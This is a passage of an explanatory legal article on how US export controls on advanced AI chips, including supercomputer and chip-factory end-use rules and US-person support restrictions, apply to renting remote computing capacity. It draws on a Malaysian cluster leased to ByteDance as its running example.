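# How US End-Use and US-Person Export Controls Reach Remote Use of AI Chips

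## Renting chips and what US export law regulates

US export controls determine which goods, software and technical information may leave the United States, and who abroad may have them. Since October 2022 they have required a license to sell the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. The rules were developed for things that cross borders, but a company can rent time on a chip that stays in someone else's data center. US law's coverage of such rentals has changed several times since 2022. For most of that period, the relevant provisions concerned what a chip is used for and what Americans may help with. The government first wrote a rule specifically about remote computing in November 2026.

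Nvidia needs a license to sell its B200, a chip for training and running large AI models, to ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. The license comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces these controls. It is required even if ByteDance orders through a subsidiary outside China. As BIS explained in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), the requirement has depended on where a company is headquartered since November 17, 2023.

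In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance was working with a Southeast Asian firm, Aolani Cloud, to set up about 500 Nvidia systems in Malaysia. Tanna and Christy, who relayed the story for Reuters, put the total at roughly 36,000 B200 chips, likely to cost more than $2.5 billion. Aolani then ran about $100 million worth of hardware. It had already been leasing servers with H100s, an earlier Nvidia chip, to ByteDance since February 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. An Nvidia spokesperson said that the export rules allow clouds outside the controlled countries "by design".

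### What a renter gets

The industry calls this kind of rental infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The provider buys the machines, houses them and keeps them running. The customer logs in over the internet, uploads a program and some data, pays for the computing it uses, and downloads the results. If the program trains an AI model, the customer can download the model, which is a file of numbers, and run it on other hardware. The customer keeps the results after the lease ends, and the chips stay at the provider's site throughout.

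The customer never gets control of the machine. Heim and Egan (2023) argued in a comment to BIS, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, that this makes renting easier to police than selling. After a sale, the seller has little say over whether the buyer passes the chip on or pools it with others for military work. A cloud provider supplies computing power continuously, tracks each customer's use for billing, and can cut a customer off.

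The argument works well for a large US provider with many customers. It's weaker for a cluster like the Malaysian one, where a foreign company decides whether to cut off a customer and may have little business without that customer (Tom's Hardware thought it highly likely that leasing to ByteDance was Aolani's main focus). Billing records also show how much computing a customer bought, which is only a clue to how they used it.

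### Items, movements and licenses

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The EAR cover "dual-use" goods, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses. Most of the EAR's rules concern "items", which can be physical goods, software, or "technology", the EAR's word for technical information such as plans and manuals. An item within the EAR's jurisdiction is "subject to the EAR".

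The need for a license usually arises when an item moves. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export as an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States, and its *§ 734.14* defines a reexport as one from one foreign country to another. Both definitions also include releasing technology or source code to a foreign person, even if nothing crosses a border, which lawyers call a "deemed" export or reexport. A transfer (in-country) is a change of an item's end use or end user within one foreign country.

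The servers in the Malaysian cluster reach Malaysia by export or reexport. If Aolani sold them to a ByteDance subsidiary there, that would be a transfer. When ByteDance's engineers log in remotely, nothing ships and the machines keep the same owner. Only the phrase "end use" in these definitions might cover remote access, since one could argue that a data center's machines change their use when it takes on a new kind of customer. BIS relied on that idea in the November 2026 control on data centers.

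Chips made in Taiwan can also be subject to the EAR under BIS's foreign direct product rules. These rules cover foreign-made items that are the direct product of certain US technology or software, or of a plant that depends on them. BIS added two such rules in October 2022, one for advanced computing and one for supercomputers.

A license is BIS's permission for a particular transaction or set of transactions. The policy for reviewing applications matters about as much as the requirement to apply. Under a "presumption of denial" an applicant should expect a refusal, while under "case-by-case" review the outcome is open. Many of the chip rules apply to Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China, Russia, Iran and Cuba. Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that Hong Kong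 counts as part of China for this purpose. Macau isn't in the group, so BIS names it separately.

Several of the controls apply only to people who know something about where an item or a service will end up. The legal definition of knowledge is broader than the everyday one. As quoted in Compliance & Enforcement, a New York University blog, it covers positive knowledge of a circumstance and also "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". BIS can infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or willful avoidance of them. A supplier may therefore "know" that a customer is a front for a missile program if it has good reason to suspect this and deliberately avoids asking, but probably doesn't if it had no warning signs and asked sensible questions.

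### Three kinds of control

An item-based control depends on what the item is and where or to whom it goes. In its October 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) added two entries to the Commerce Control List, the EAR's catalogue of sensitive items: 3A090 for high-performance chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. Anyone who exports or reexports a 3A090 chip to China, or transfers one within China, needs a license whatever the buyer's purpose, whether the buyer is a hospital or a weapons laboratory. The requirement applies to whoever moves the chip, regardless of nationality, so a reseller in Singapore has the same duty as Nvidia.

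An end-use control depends on what an item will be used for and whether the person moving it knows about that use. Under the 2022 supercomputer control, anyone who knows that certain chips or computers are headed for a supercomputer in China needs a license to move them, even if the chips are too weak to fall under 3A090. The EAR defines a supercomputer by its performance and physical size. This control, too, binds people of any nationality, but only if the item they move is subject to the EAR.

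A US-person control depends on who is acting. US persons are citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organized under US law and their foreign branches, and anyone physically in the United States. Section 744.6 of the EAR restricts their "support", which covers services as well as shipments, for activities such as missile programs and chemical weapons. In October 2022 BIS extended the restriction to the development and production of certain advanced chips in China. Even if the machines on an advanced production line there are all Japanese and nothing in the building is subject to the EAR, an American engineer who services them may need a license that a Japanese engineer doing the same work doesn't need.

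The item-based and end-use controls can stop a chip from reaching a data center, but they do not obviously apply to a customer who logs in afterwards. The US-person control does not require an item to move, so it can apply to the rental itself. It binds only US persons, however, and only for the activities listed in § 744.6.

### Why renting fell outside

BIS settled its position on renting computing capacity well before the current generation of AI. In October 2008, a company asked how the EAR applied to grid and cloud computing, in which customers run programs on remote machines. In a letter of January 13, 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) answered that providing computing capacity is a service and isn't subject to the EAR. It reasoned from the definition of an export that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". If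 the provider also sends the customer controlled software or an unpublished manual, the EAR covers those items but still not the computing. The provider normally isn't the exporter of the customer's results either, because the customer benefits from sending them abroad. BIS therefore concluded that providers have no general duty to ask about their customers' nationality.

The letter included two qualifications, both relevant to what BIS did later. One concerned § 744.6, which covers services even when they involve nothing subject to the EAR. Under that section, a US provider needs a license if it knows that its computing will directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. This requirement can't have applied often in practice. The company had told BIS that a provider can't see the programs its customers run, and such a provider will seldom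 know enough to need a license.

The other qualification concerns License Exception APP, which let exporters ship certain computers without an individual license on the condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria didn't use them, in person or remotely. BIS wrote that the condition still holds when the computer's new owner uses it to sell a service that is itself outside the EAR. It then largely withdrew this claim by saying that the condition doesn't apply where a cloud spreads work over many machines and nobody can tell which customer used which. So even in 2009 BIS thought that it could attach terms about remote use to the export of a machine. The practical difficulty of telling who used which machine is smaller when a single customer leases a cluster of AI chips for months.

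Two more opinions extended the reasoning. The first, on cloud computing and deemed exports, is dated January 11, 2011 in a list of BIS's *Advisory Opinions*. Burns (2013), in a lawyer's slides for university administrators, summarized it as saying that a cloud provider's foreign IT staff raise no problem because the provider isn't an exporter. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), issued that November, considered customers who use software on a remote server without downloading it. It found no export of software, and so no license requirement, even where the users were foreign governments and the software was encryption software of a restricted type. DeButts (2014), a lawyer writing for cloud companies, thought the three opinions together fully explained how those companies could serve customers abroad without export licenses.

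An advisory opinion answers one company's question, and BIS warned in 2009 that different facts might lead to different obligations. Still, people on various sides of the policy debate treated BIS's position as settled. *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud* (2023), from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, described the controls at the time as leaving Chinese companies free to use restricted chips through cloud providers. Heim and Egan wrote the same that December. Neither publication supported a blanket ban on cloud access for China. In 2025, Representative Michael Lawler introduced a bill to extend export controls to remote access, arguing that "physical export controls" don't apply to it. The House has passed the bill, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

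### The October 2022 package

All the later measures build on the rule that BIS released on October 7, 2022. It contained the chip and computer entries, the supercomputer control and the restriction on US persons' support for Chinese chipmaking. It also put new controls on equipment for making advanced chips and on items headed for factories that make them. The Entity List is a register of foreign parties that can receive specified items only under license. For 28 Chinese organizations already on it, BIS widened the range of foreign-made goods that need a license. Most applications to send the newly controlled chips to China would face a presumption of denial. The provisions took effect in stages between October 7 and October 21, and BIS collected public comments afterwards.

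BIS gave three main reasons, all about how China uses computing power. It wrote that the Chinese military was using advanced chips and supercomputers to make faster and more accurate decisions, and to run autonomous systems for tasks such as radar and jamming. It also said that weapons designers were using them for calculations on nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and that the authorities were using AI to monitor and track citizens without regard for their rights. Some of the concern was about particular organizations. Four of the 28 had been on the Entity List since 2015 because of supercomputers that the US government believed were being used for nuclear explosive work.

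China's policy of "military-civil fusion" aims to remove the barriers between civilian industry and the armed forces. BIS reasoned that this makes it hard to tell which goods will serve a restricted purpose, so a control that applies only when the seller knows of such a purpose would miss many of them. BIS therefore requires a license for sales of the chips to any buyer in China, not just the military. It also requires one for US persons who help make the most advanced chips there, even when they can't determine the chips' final use.

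The item-based and supercomputer controls covered hardware going to China, but the harms on BIS's list come from computation, which gives the same answer in Malaysia as in Shanghai. How much this mismatch between aims and means matters depends on the harm. Weapons designers would presumably hesitate to run secret codes on a foreign company's machines, but a company training a large AI model has much less reason to care where the chips are.

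### How the rules measure a chip

Since October 2023 the main yardstick for a chip has been its total processing performance (TPP). To work it out, take the number of operations that the chip can perform per second, in trillions, and multiply by the bit length of the operation, which is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. In the EAR's notation,

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length},$$

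where MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. Such a step multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third, so it counts as two operations, which is where the 2 comes from. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

The H100, in its most powerful common version, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or roughly 495 trillion multiply-accumulate steps. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800. With 8-bit numbers the chip runs twice as fast, but the bit length is halved, so the TPP is the same. Multiplying by bit length thus prevents a designer from lowering a chip's score just by quoting its speed at another precision. A TPP of 4,800 is enough to bring a data-center chip under 3A090, and the H100 has more than three times that. TPP also adds up across chips, and the 2026 data-center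 control uses such totals. A thousand H100s have an aggregate TPP of about 15.8 million.

### Main measures, 2022 to 2026

- October 7, 2022: BIS releases the first package of controls on advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking.
- October 25, 2023: BIS publishes *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which brings in the headquarters test from November 17, and asks the public what to do about IaaS.
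- January 15, 2025: BIS publishes the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, with worldwide licensing for advanced chips and a control on the weights of certain AI models.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it won't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and issues guidance on training AI models for Chinese companies.
- January 15, 2026: BIS revises its review policy for certain chip exports to China. Among the conditions in the Federal Register (2026) is that the recipient must screen its customers to prevent unauthorized remote access.
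- May 31, 2026: BIS issues its guidance on the headquarters test.
- November 19, 2026: *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also from BIS, takes effect. It requires a license to send advanced chips to a data center that the sender knows will supply significant computing power to companies with headquarters in D:5 countries or Macau, and it formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule. The text speaks of "Super Intelligence" (SI) where earlier rules had AI, following Executive Order 14434.

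## End-use controls on supercomputers and advanced chip factories

The October 2022 package put its end-use controls in a new section of the EAR, § 744.23. One part covers supercomputers in China, and another covers Chinese factories that make advanced chips. Neither mentions cloud computing, but both can affect cloud business, because a supercomputer still counts as one if its owner rents it out, and a chip factory can develop its products on rented computers.

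### Who needs a license for a supercomputer

The text that the Bureau of Industry and Security adopted took effect for supercomputers on October 21, 2022. It requires a person to get a license to export, reexport or transfer an item if the item is on a list of chips and computers and the person also knows that it is destined for certain activities connected with a supercomputer in China.

The list covers chips from six entries of the Commerce Control List, and computers, electronic assemblies and components from an overlapping set of six. Some entries cover ordinary goods. One company complained that even a standard laptop would need a license if used in a supercomputer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) replied that its definition of a supercomputer was clear, but didn't dispute the point about the laptop. The list leaves out 3A090 and 4A090, the entries for advanced AI chips and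 the computers that contain them, presumably because those already need a license for China. The control therefore mostly adds weaker hardware used alongside such chips, such as the general-purpose processors in the same servers, and it doesn't cover software.

Much of this hardware is made abroad, but the foreign direct product rule for supercomputers has nearly the same scope as § 744.23. A seller's knowledge that a processor covered by that rule is going into a Chinese supercomputer therefore both makes the processor subject to the EAR and triggers the license requirement.

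The seller must have this knowledge, as the EAR broadly defines it, when the item moves. BIS told exporters to evaluate the information they receive in the normal course of business, but wrote that it doesn't expect them to collect a signed statement from every computer user in China.

The activities include development, production, operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. The 2022 text also listed "use", which elsewhere in the EAR means all of the last six together. Because BIS also listed those six separately, any one of them is enough. Building an item into a component that will go into a supercomputer also counts, so the control can apply to a company that sells a chip to a server maker. BIS confirmed in 2023 that merely selling a finished supercomputer isn't one of the activities, but warned that a person who sells one knowing of a violation of § 744.23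 could violate a different provision.

Finally, the supercomputer must be in China or on its way there. If all the conditions hold, no license exception is available and the applicant faces a presumption of denial. BIS expected the supercomputer control to add only five license applications a year, compared with 1,600 for the new chip and computer entries. Perhaps it thought that few sellers would apply when denial was likely.

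### The definition of a supercomputer

For the EAR, a supercomputer is a computing system with a combined maximum theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, or at least 200 petaflops in 32-bit arithmetic, within a space of 41,600 cubic feet or less. A petaflop here is a thousand trillion ($10^{15}$) calculations per second on numbers with a fractional part. Arithmetic with 64-bit numbers, also called double precision, is much more exact than arithmetic with 32-bit numbers, or single precision. In symbols, a system qualifies if

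$$\left(P_{64} \ge 100 \ \text{ or } \ P_{32} \ge 200\right) \ \text{ and } \ V \le 41{,}600,$$

where $P_{64}$ and $P_{32}$ are its capacities in petaflops and $V$ is its volume in cubic feet. Because the capacity is theoretical, a cluster that stands idle half the time counts the same as one that runs day and night.

A note to the definition explains the volume. A rack of servers measuring 4 by 4 by 6.5 feet takes up 104 cubic feet, so the limit corresponds to 400 racks side by side, on 6,400 square feet of floor. The space may include gaps between racks and extend over adjacent floors.

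Another note describes a typical supercomputer as thousands of "closely coupled" processor cores. In response to a comment, BIS said that the note adds no requirement to the definition. BIS explained that the phrase refers to cores that work in parallel in one location over a fast connection such as InfiniBand or Ethernet, and excludes computers linked over long distances through the internet. Nearly every data center connects its machines by InfiniBand or Ethernet, so an operator would probably find it hard to argue that a hall full of AI servers is many small systems.

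### How many AI chips make a supercomputer

The number of chips needed to reach the threshold is the threshold divided by the peak speed of one chip. Nvidia's data sheets give two 64-bit speeds for the A100, introduced in 2020, and its successor, the H100, so the result depends on which speed is used. Both chips can do 64-bit arithmetic on their ordinary cores or, about twice as fast, on "tensor cores", which are circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. The H100 figures below are for the SXM version, the most powerful common one.

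| Chip | Arithmetic | Peak speed per chip (teraflops) | Threshold (petaflops) | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 64-bit, tensor cores | 19.5 | 100 | 5,129 |
| A100 | 64-bit, ordinary cores | 9.7 | 100 | 10,310 |
| A100 | 32-bit, ordinary cores | 19.5 | 200 | 10,257 |
| H100 | 64-bit, tensor cores | 67 | 100 | 1,493 |
| H100 | 64-bit, ordinary cores | 34 | 100 | 2,942 |
| H100 | 32-bit, ordinary cores | 67 | 200 | 2,986 |

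Since the definition refers to maximum capacity, the tensor-core figures seem the right ones to use for 64-bit arithmetic. Reaching either threshold is enough, so the lowest count for each chip applies, which is about 5,100 A100s or 1,500 H100s.

Nvidia also advertises much higher speeds for a format called TF32, at 156 teraflops for the A100 and about 495 for the H100. These probably shouldn't count as 32-bit speeds, because TF32 keeps only 19 bits of each number it multiplies, which isn't single precision in the usual sense. If they did count, 1,283 A100s or 405 H100s would be enough.

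The volume limit hardly matters for clusters like these. If a rack holds four eight-chip servers, 1,493 H100s fit into 47 racks, and the limit allows for 400. To stay under the threshold by spreading the machines out, an operator would have to put fewer than four H100s, less than half a server, in each rack's worth of space.

### A yardstick from scientific computing

A simulation of a nuclear explosion, or of the air around a hypersonic missile, runs in many small steps. Rounding errors can build up from step to step, so programmers generally use 64-bit numbers. Training an AI model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers that don't have to be exact. Developers do most of it with 16 bits or fewer because the chips run much faster that way. The H100 is roughly 15 times as fast at 16 bits as at 64, but that extra speed doesn't count toward the definition of a supercomputer.

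This causes problems when a chip designer sacrifices 64-bit speed to make room for AI arithmetic. Nvidia rates the B200, the chip in the Malaysian cluster, at roughly 40 teraflops in 64-bit arithmetic and 80 in 32-bit. It takes about 2,500 B200s to reach the supercomputer threshold, a thousand more than with the older H100. Each B200 also does more than twice as much 16-bit arithmetic as an H100, so an AI company could install nearly four times as much training capacity in B200s before reaching the threshold. A chip with no 64-bit circuits would count only through its 32-bit speed.

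TPP, the measure for individual chips, works better because it uses whichever bit length gives a chip the highest score. The H100 would score about 4,300 on its 64-bit speed alone, below the 4,800 threshold in 3A090, but its 16-bit speed puts it well above that threshold.

The poor fit makes little difference for the largest AI clusters, which contain tens of thousands of chips and pass the threshold many times over, whichever speed one uses. It matters more for clusters of one or two thousand chips. These are large enough to train useful models, but whether they count as supercomputers depends on chip features that have little to do with AI.

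### Supplying a cluster that its owner rents out

Suppose a Chinese cloud company bought 6,000 A100s before October 2022. Together the chips can do 117 petaflops of 64-bit arithmetic, so if they work as one system, the company owns a supercomputer. It rents the chips by the hour to hospitals, game studios and universities. A distributor in Singapore wants to sell the company ordinary processors for the servers that hold the chips. If the processors are on the list and subject to the EAR, and the distributor knows what they are for, the distributor needs a license. The customers' purposes make no difference, because the definition of a supercomputer depends only on the machine.

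The supercomputer control also applies to spare parts. Exporters can usually send parts for a lawfully exported computer under a license exception called RPL, which covers servicing and replacement. BIS gave the example of an item that would ordinarily qualify for export to China under RPL but loses that eligibility if it is for a supercomputer there. A commenter asked BIS to exempt equipment that had reached China lawfully before the 2022 rule. BIS refused, saying that parts are important to keeping such machines running and that it would no longer support their use in China. This may be the most troublesome part of the control for the owner of a rental business, since a cluster that runs around the clock needs a steady supply of parts.

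Taking a machine to a workshop for repair can require a license even if both the machine and the workshop are in China. BIS considers this a transfer because the repairer puts the machine to a different use, namely repairing it, and so becomes a new end user. It rejected a company's argument that there is no transfer because the workshop doesn't ultimately use the machine. If the repairer comes to the machine and the owner keeps possession and control of it, there is no transfer, but any listed spare parts the repairer brings would still need a license if they are subject to the EAR.

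It's less clear how far the control extends to other equipment in the building. BIS agreed that an item falls outside the section if nobody uses it in one of the listed activities, and told the exporter of an office network to check how the network relates to those activities. BIS contradicted itself on separate data storage units. It wrote that such a unit is not a component of a computer and that it doesn't consider the unit controlled, but in the next sentence it called the unit a "component" for the purposes of the same provision. A careful storage supplier would have to ask BIS or apply for a license.

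### Machines outside China

At 40 teraflops each, the 36,000 B200s planned for Malaysia would have a combined 64-bit capacity of about 1,440 petaflops, more than 14 times the threshold. About 35 of the 500 systems would be enough to reach it. The supercomputer control still doesn't cover them, even though a Chinese company will use them, because they aren't in China or bound for it. It would cover a cluster that large in Shanghai even if the cluster served only German customers.

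A commenter pointed out this gap soon after the 2022 rule. The commenter said Chinese users could move their work to computers in other countries, perhaps including the United States, and that even close US partners might let them because they had no matching control. The commenter also observed that BIS had restricted US persons' support for Chinese chip factories but not for supercomputing, and asked how BIS's old opinions on cloud computing applied. BIS replied that it was also concerned about this workaround and was still considering how to respond, and in the same rule it asked the public for suggestions.

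Extending the control to machines abroad would have been only a partial answer, because renting out time on an existing cluster doesn't move any hardware. Customers do upload programs, but software isn't on the list.

The knowledge requirement leaves a further gap, even inside China. A supplier may ship parts for a 50-petaflop cluster that the owner later doubles in size with machines from another supplier. The first supplier needed no license because it did not know of a supercomputer when it shipped. Industry commenters called the definition a "moving target" for this reason and asked for a list of the machines concerned. BIS promised to add more organizations to the Entity List as it identified them. It also added "red flags", warning signs that oblige an exporter to look further, such as when a customer says it plans to build a supercomputer or is known to make things for companies that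 work on supercomputers.

### The control on advanced chip factories

The part of § 744.23 on chip factories took effect on October 7, 2022, two weeks before the part on supercomputers. It covers far more items. A person needs a license for anything at all that is subject to the EAR, down to screws and tubing, on knowing that it will go into developing or producing chips at a factory in China that makes advanced ones. As BIS wrote the control in 2022, a factory makes advanced chips if it produces any of these:

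- logic chips, such as processors and AI chips, with non-planar transistors or a process of 16/14 nanometers or less (in a non-planar transistor, part of the structure stands up from the surface of the silicon);
- NAND memory, the kind used for long-term storage, with 128 layers or more;
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, with a half-pitch of 18 nanometers or less (half-pitch is half the distance between repeated features on the chip).

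The nanometer figures are less exact than they look. A commenter pointed out that "technology node", the term for a generation of manufacturing processes, has no consistent technical meaning, and that factories can make small features with equipment meant for larger ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security accepted this in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) and tied the term to figures in a 2016 industry roadmap. The same rule defined "advanced-node integrated circuits" for the entire EAR.

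The test depends on what the factory makes, even if the item is for something else. If a factory has one production line for 14-nanometer processors and another for simple washing-machine chips, a seller needs a license even for goods meant for the washing-machine line. BIS therefore does not have to find out which line received which delivery, but a seller must know about parts of a customer's business unrelated to the sale.

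BIS also requires a license when a seller of chipmaking equipment, materials, software or technology knows that they will be used to make chips at a Chinese factory but doesn't know whether the factory makes advanced ones. Under most end-use controls, a seller who honestly doesn't know about the forbidden use doesn't violate the rule. Commenters objected that this shift in the burden was unprecedented. BIS pointed to a similar provision for rockets and drones, then about 19 years old, which requires a license if sellers can't determine how far the rocket will fly.

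The supercomputer control has no such provision. Adding one would greatly affect computing services, because cloud providers often know little about what their customers are running.

Companies asked BIS to publish a list of the factories concerned, partly because two exporters who investigate the same factory may reach different conclusions. BIS replied that it preferred to name organizations on the Entity List where it could, but the list would never be complete and exporters would still have to make their own inquiries. One of its red flags is a customer whose website or marketing, before October 2022, advertised the ability to make advanced chips.

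### Amendments from 2023 to early 2025

BIS has revised § 744.23 several times. In January 2023 it extended the controls from China to Macau. Two rules issued in October 2023, which mostly took effect on November 17, extended them further to every country in Country Group D:5. BIS also added the headquarters test for sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies abroad, and a control on certain chip-production technology that Chinese companies develop.

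Other changes narrowed the section. The 2022 text had required a license for any item subject to the EAR that would help develop or produce chipmaking equipment in China. BIS agreed that this was too broad and limited the requirement to items listed on the Commerce Control List. BIS also excluded "back-end" steps such as assembly, testing and packaging from the factory control, if they don't change the chip's technology level.

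The Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, a consolidated text dated February 25, 2025, shows the result of these and later amendments. The supercomputer control covers the same items as in 2022. There is still no license exception for supercomputers or chip factories, but the policy for reviewing applications has become more varied. An application for a Chinese company still faces a presumption of denial in most cases. There is a presumption of approval for end users headquartered in the United States or a country on either of two lists of US partners, unless they are majority-owned by a company from a D:5 country or Macau. BIS reviews an application case by case if a foreign product outside the section's requirements would do the same job. An American company that runs a large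 cluster in China therefore still needs a license for listed parts, but can expect to get it.

The factory control no longer applies to goods for certain factories that BIS has named on the Entity List under a separate set of requirements. A December 2024 rule also changed the test for advanced DRAM, with compliance required from the end of that month, so the 18-nanometer figure describes only the original control.

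### Chip-design software and rented simulation

Engineers design chips with specialized software. Electronic computer-aided design (ECAD) software helps them lay out billions of transistors and check that the circuit will work. Technology computer-aided design (TCAD) software simulates the physics of manufacturing and of the finished transistor. Both require a lot of computing power, so they are well suited to running in the cloud.

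The 2022 control did not fit design work well, because it referred to developing or producing chips "at" a factory, and many chip companies have other firms make their chips. By February 2025 the section contained a paragraph for these companies. Under the text published by the Bureau of Industry and Security, a person needs a license to export, reexport or transfer ECAD or TCAD software or technology if they know it will be used to design an advanced-node chip for production in Macau or a D:5 country. The designers' location doesn't matter. The paragraph covers a team in Munich designing such a chip for a factory in Shanghai, but not a team in Shanghai whose chip will be made in Taiwan, though other controls may well apply to the Shanghai team.

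Whether the paragraph applies to a cloud customer depends first on whether the customer receives a copy of the software. If the Shanghai engineers download an ECAD program from a server in California, the vendor has exported software and needs a license if it knows they are designing an advanced chip for a Chinese factory. If they instead run the program on the vendor's server, the software stays there, and by the reasoning of BIS's 2014 opinion on cloud storefronts, no one needs a license under § 744.23 for the remote use.

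A hosted service can lose this advantage in several ways. Many services require the customer to install a small program locally, and sending that program is an export. Designers may also need technical data about the factory's process, and a vendor who sends them controlled technology has exported it. Finally, the vendor may copy the software to a data center closer to its customers. Suppose it uses one in Singapore to serve a Chinese design team whose chips will be made in Shanghai. The copy is an export to Singapore, the vendor knows what it is for, and the paragraph doesn't require the software to go to China. On a plain reading, the vendor needs a license even though the customers never receive the program.

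Section 744.23 is harder to apply when a chip factory rents servers for simulation than when it buys them. If a factory in Shanghai that makes advanced chips buys servers to simulate a new process, the seller needs a license however weak the servers are, because they are items for developing chips at that factory. If the factory instead rents servers in Singapore, the rental isn't an export. Section 744.23 could then cover only the earlier shipment of the servers to Singapore, and only if the shipper already knew of the factory's plans.

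Even then, the wording is ambiguous. Under the 2022 text, a supplier could have argued that servers in Singapore aren't "at" a factory in China, and BIS could have answered that the engineers who control them are. The 2025 text refers to items for the development or production of chips "destined to" a factory. Chips normally leave factories, so BIS may have meant that the items are destined to the factory. In that case the control doesn't cover servers in Singapore, but it might if "destined to" describes the chips.

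A company that ships servers to a general cloud provider seldom knows who will rent them, so these end-use controls usually don't require it to seek a license. They could require one for a data center built around one known customer. BIS later based § 744.24, its November 2026 control, on that kind of knowledge about a data center's customers.

An American cloud provider that rents simulation capacity to an advanced Chinese factory must also consider the restriction on US persons' support.

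### Software keys

A company that has downloaded a design program often can't run it without a software key, a short piece of code that unlocks the program for a set period. Vendors commonly sell access by the year and send a new key at each renewal. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) clarified how export controls apply to these keys in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), effective December 2, 2024. A key has the same classification as the software it unlocks. A key for hardware takes the classification of the matching software entry, so a key for a device in entry 5A992 falls under 5D992. The rule covers both new keys and keys that renew an existing license, and BIS mentioned ECAD tools among the products concerned.

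A vendor may need a license to renew software that a customer already has. A Chinese chip designer may have downloaded its ECAD software years ago, when the vendor needed no license. When the customer's one-year key expires, the vendor has to send a new one. Sending the key is an export, and the key has the same classification as the program. If the vendor now knows that the customer is designing an advanced chip for production in China, it needs a license to send the key. Without that license, the customer can't run the program. The effect is similar to a cloud provider cutting off a customer, although the software is on the customer's own machines.

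BIS described keys as allowing people to use software or hardware "by providing access to it". A key probably means code that unlocks a copy the customer holds. Read literally, the clarification might also make every password for a hosted design tool or login for a rented server a controlled item, and bring much of the cloud under export control. That would overturn what BIS had told cloud companies since 2009, which would be surprising in a provision that BIS presented as a clarification. On the narrower reading, a vendor that hosts its main program but sends customers a key for a component on their own computers would have to classify the key like the component, and could treat the password for the hosted part as before.

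## Restrictions on what US persons may support

Section 744.6 of the EAR, which restricts US persons' support for certain activities, can apply to a rental even if no item moves. But few rentals meet its conditions, because the customer's work must have some link to weapons of mass destruction, missiles or military intelligence.

US-person restrictions predate cloud computing. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted Americans' help for foreign weapons programs in 1991, and a 1994 executive order directed it to continue doing so, according to the bureau's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024).

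### Who is a US person

The EAR's definition of a US person covers US citizens, permanent residents, people protected by US immigration law, such as refugees, US companies and their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. A French engineer is therefore a US person while visiting California for a week, and a Chinese company's Delaware subsidiary is always one.

A US company's foreign subsidiary generally isn't a US person. A branch is legally part of the company that opened it, but a subsidiary is a separate company under the law of the country where it was formed. An American cloud provider's Singapore subsidiary, for example, is a Singaporean company even if the parent owns every share. The EAR's rules on foreign boycotts define "US person" more broadly, to include foreign subsidiaries that a US company controls in fact.

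An American who works for the Singapore subsidiary is still a US person, and so is a manager in Seattle who approves the subsidiary's contracts. Each needs a license if their own work counts as support. To stay outside § 744.6, the subsidiary would have to serve the customer with staff who aren't US persons and without help from headquarters. That would be difficult for a provider that runs its software and technical support from the United States.

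Aolani Cloud, the Southeast Asian operator of the Malaysian cluster, doesn't appear to be a US person. Section 744.6 binds any Americans it employs, but not the company.

### What counts as support

The eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, the government's online text of the section, defines support in four parts. A US person supports a listed use or user by:

- shipping or transmitting an item that isn't subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another, knowing that it will go to that use or user;
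- transferring such an item within a foreign country, with the same knowledge;
- facilitating either of these;
- performing "any contract, service, or employment" that the person knows may assist or benefit the use or user.

Because of the last part, a rental contract is enough to require a license. If an American provider rents a cluster to a laboratory it knows is designing a missile for China, the provider needs a license regardless of where the chips are or who made them. The other end-use controls in the same part of the EAR cover only movements of items, as the general provisions in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control Policy* (2024) show.

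When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote its 2009 letter on cloud computing, a provider needed a license if it knew that its service would "directly assist" a weapons program. BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021), which took effect that March, lowered the threshold to knowledge that the service "will support" one. BIS took the change from ECRA, which refers to activities that "may support" weapons work. A company that stored backup files for a missile designer could once have argued that its help was only indirect, but that argument is much weaker now.

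The newer wording is hard to apply in borderline cases. It covers a provider that *knows* its service *may* assist a listed use, and almost any computing service may do so. Presumably BIS means that the provider must be aware of a particular connection between the customer and the listed use, or of a high probability of one, since otherwise every American company with a customer in China would need a license.

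### The uses and users on the list

| Listed use or user | Where the restriction applies | How BIS reviews applications |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosive devices | All countries except a list of US partners | Denial if the support would make a material contribution |
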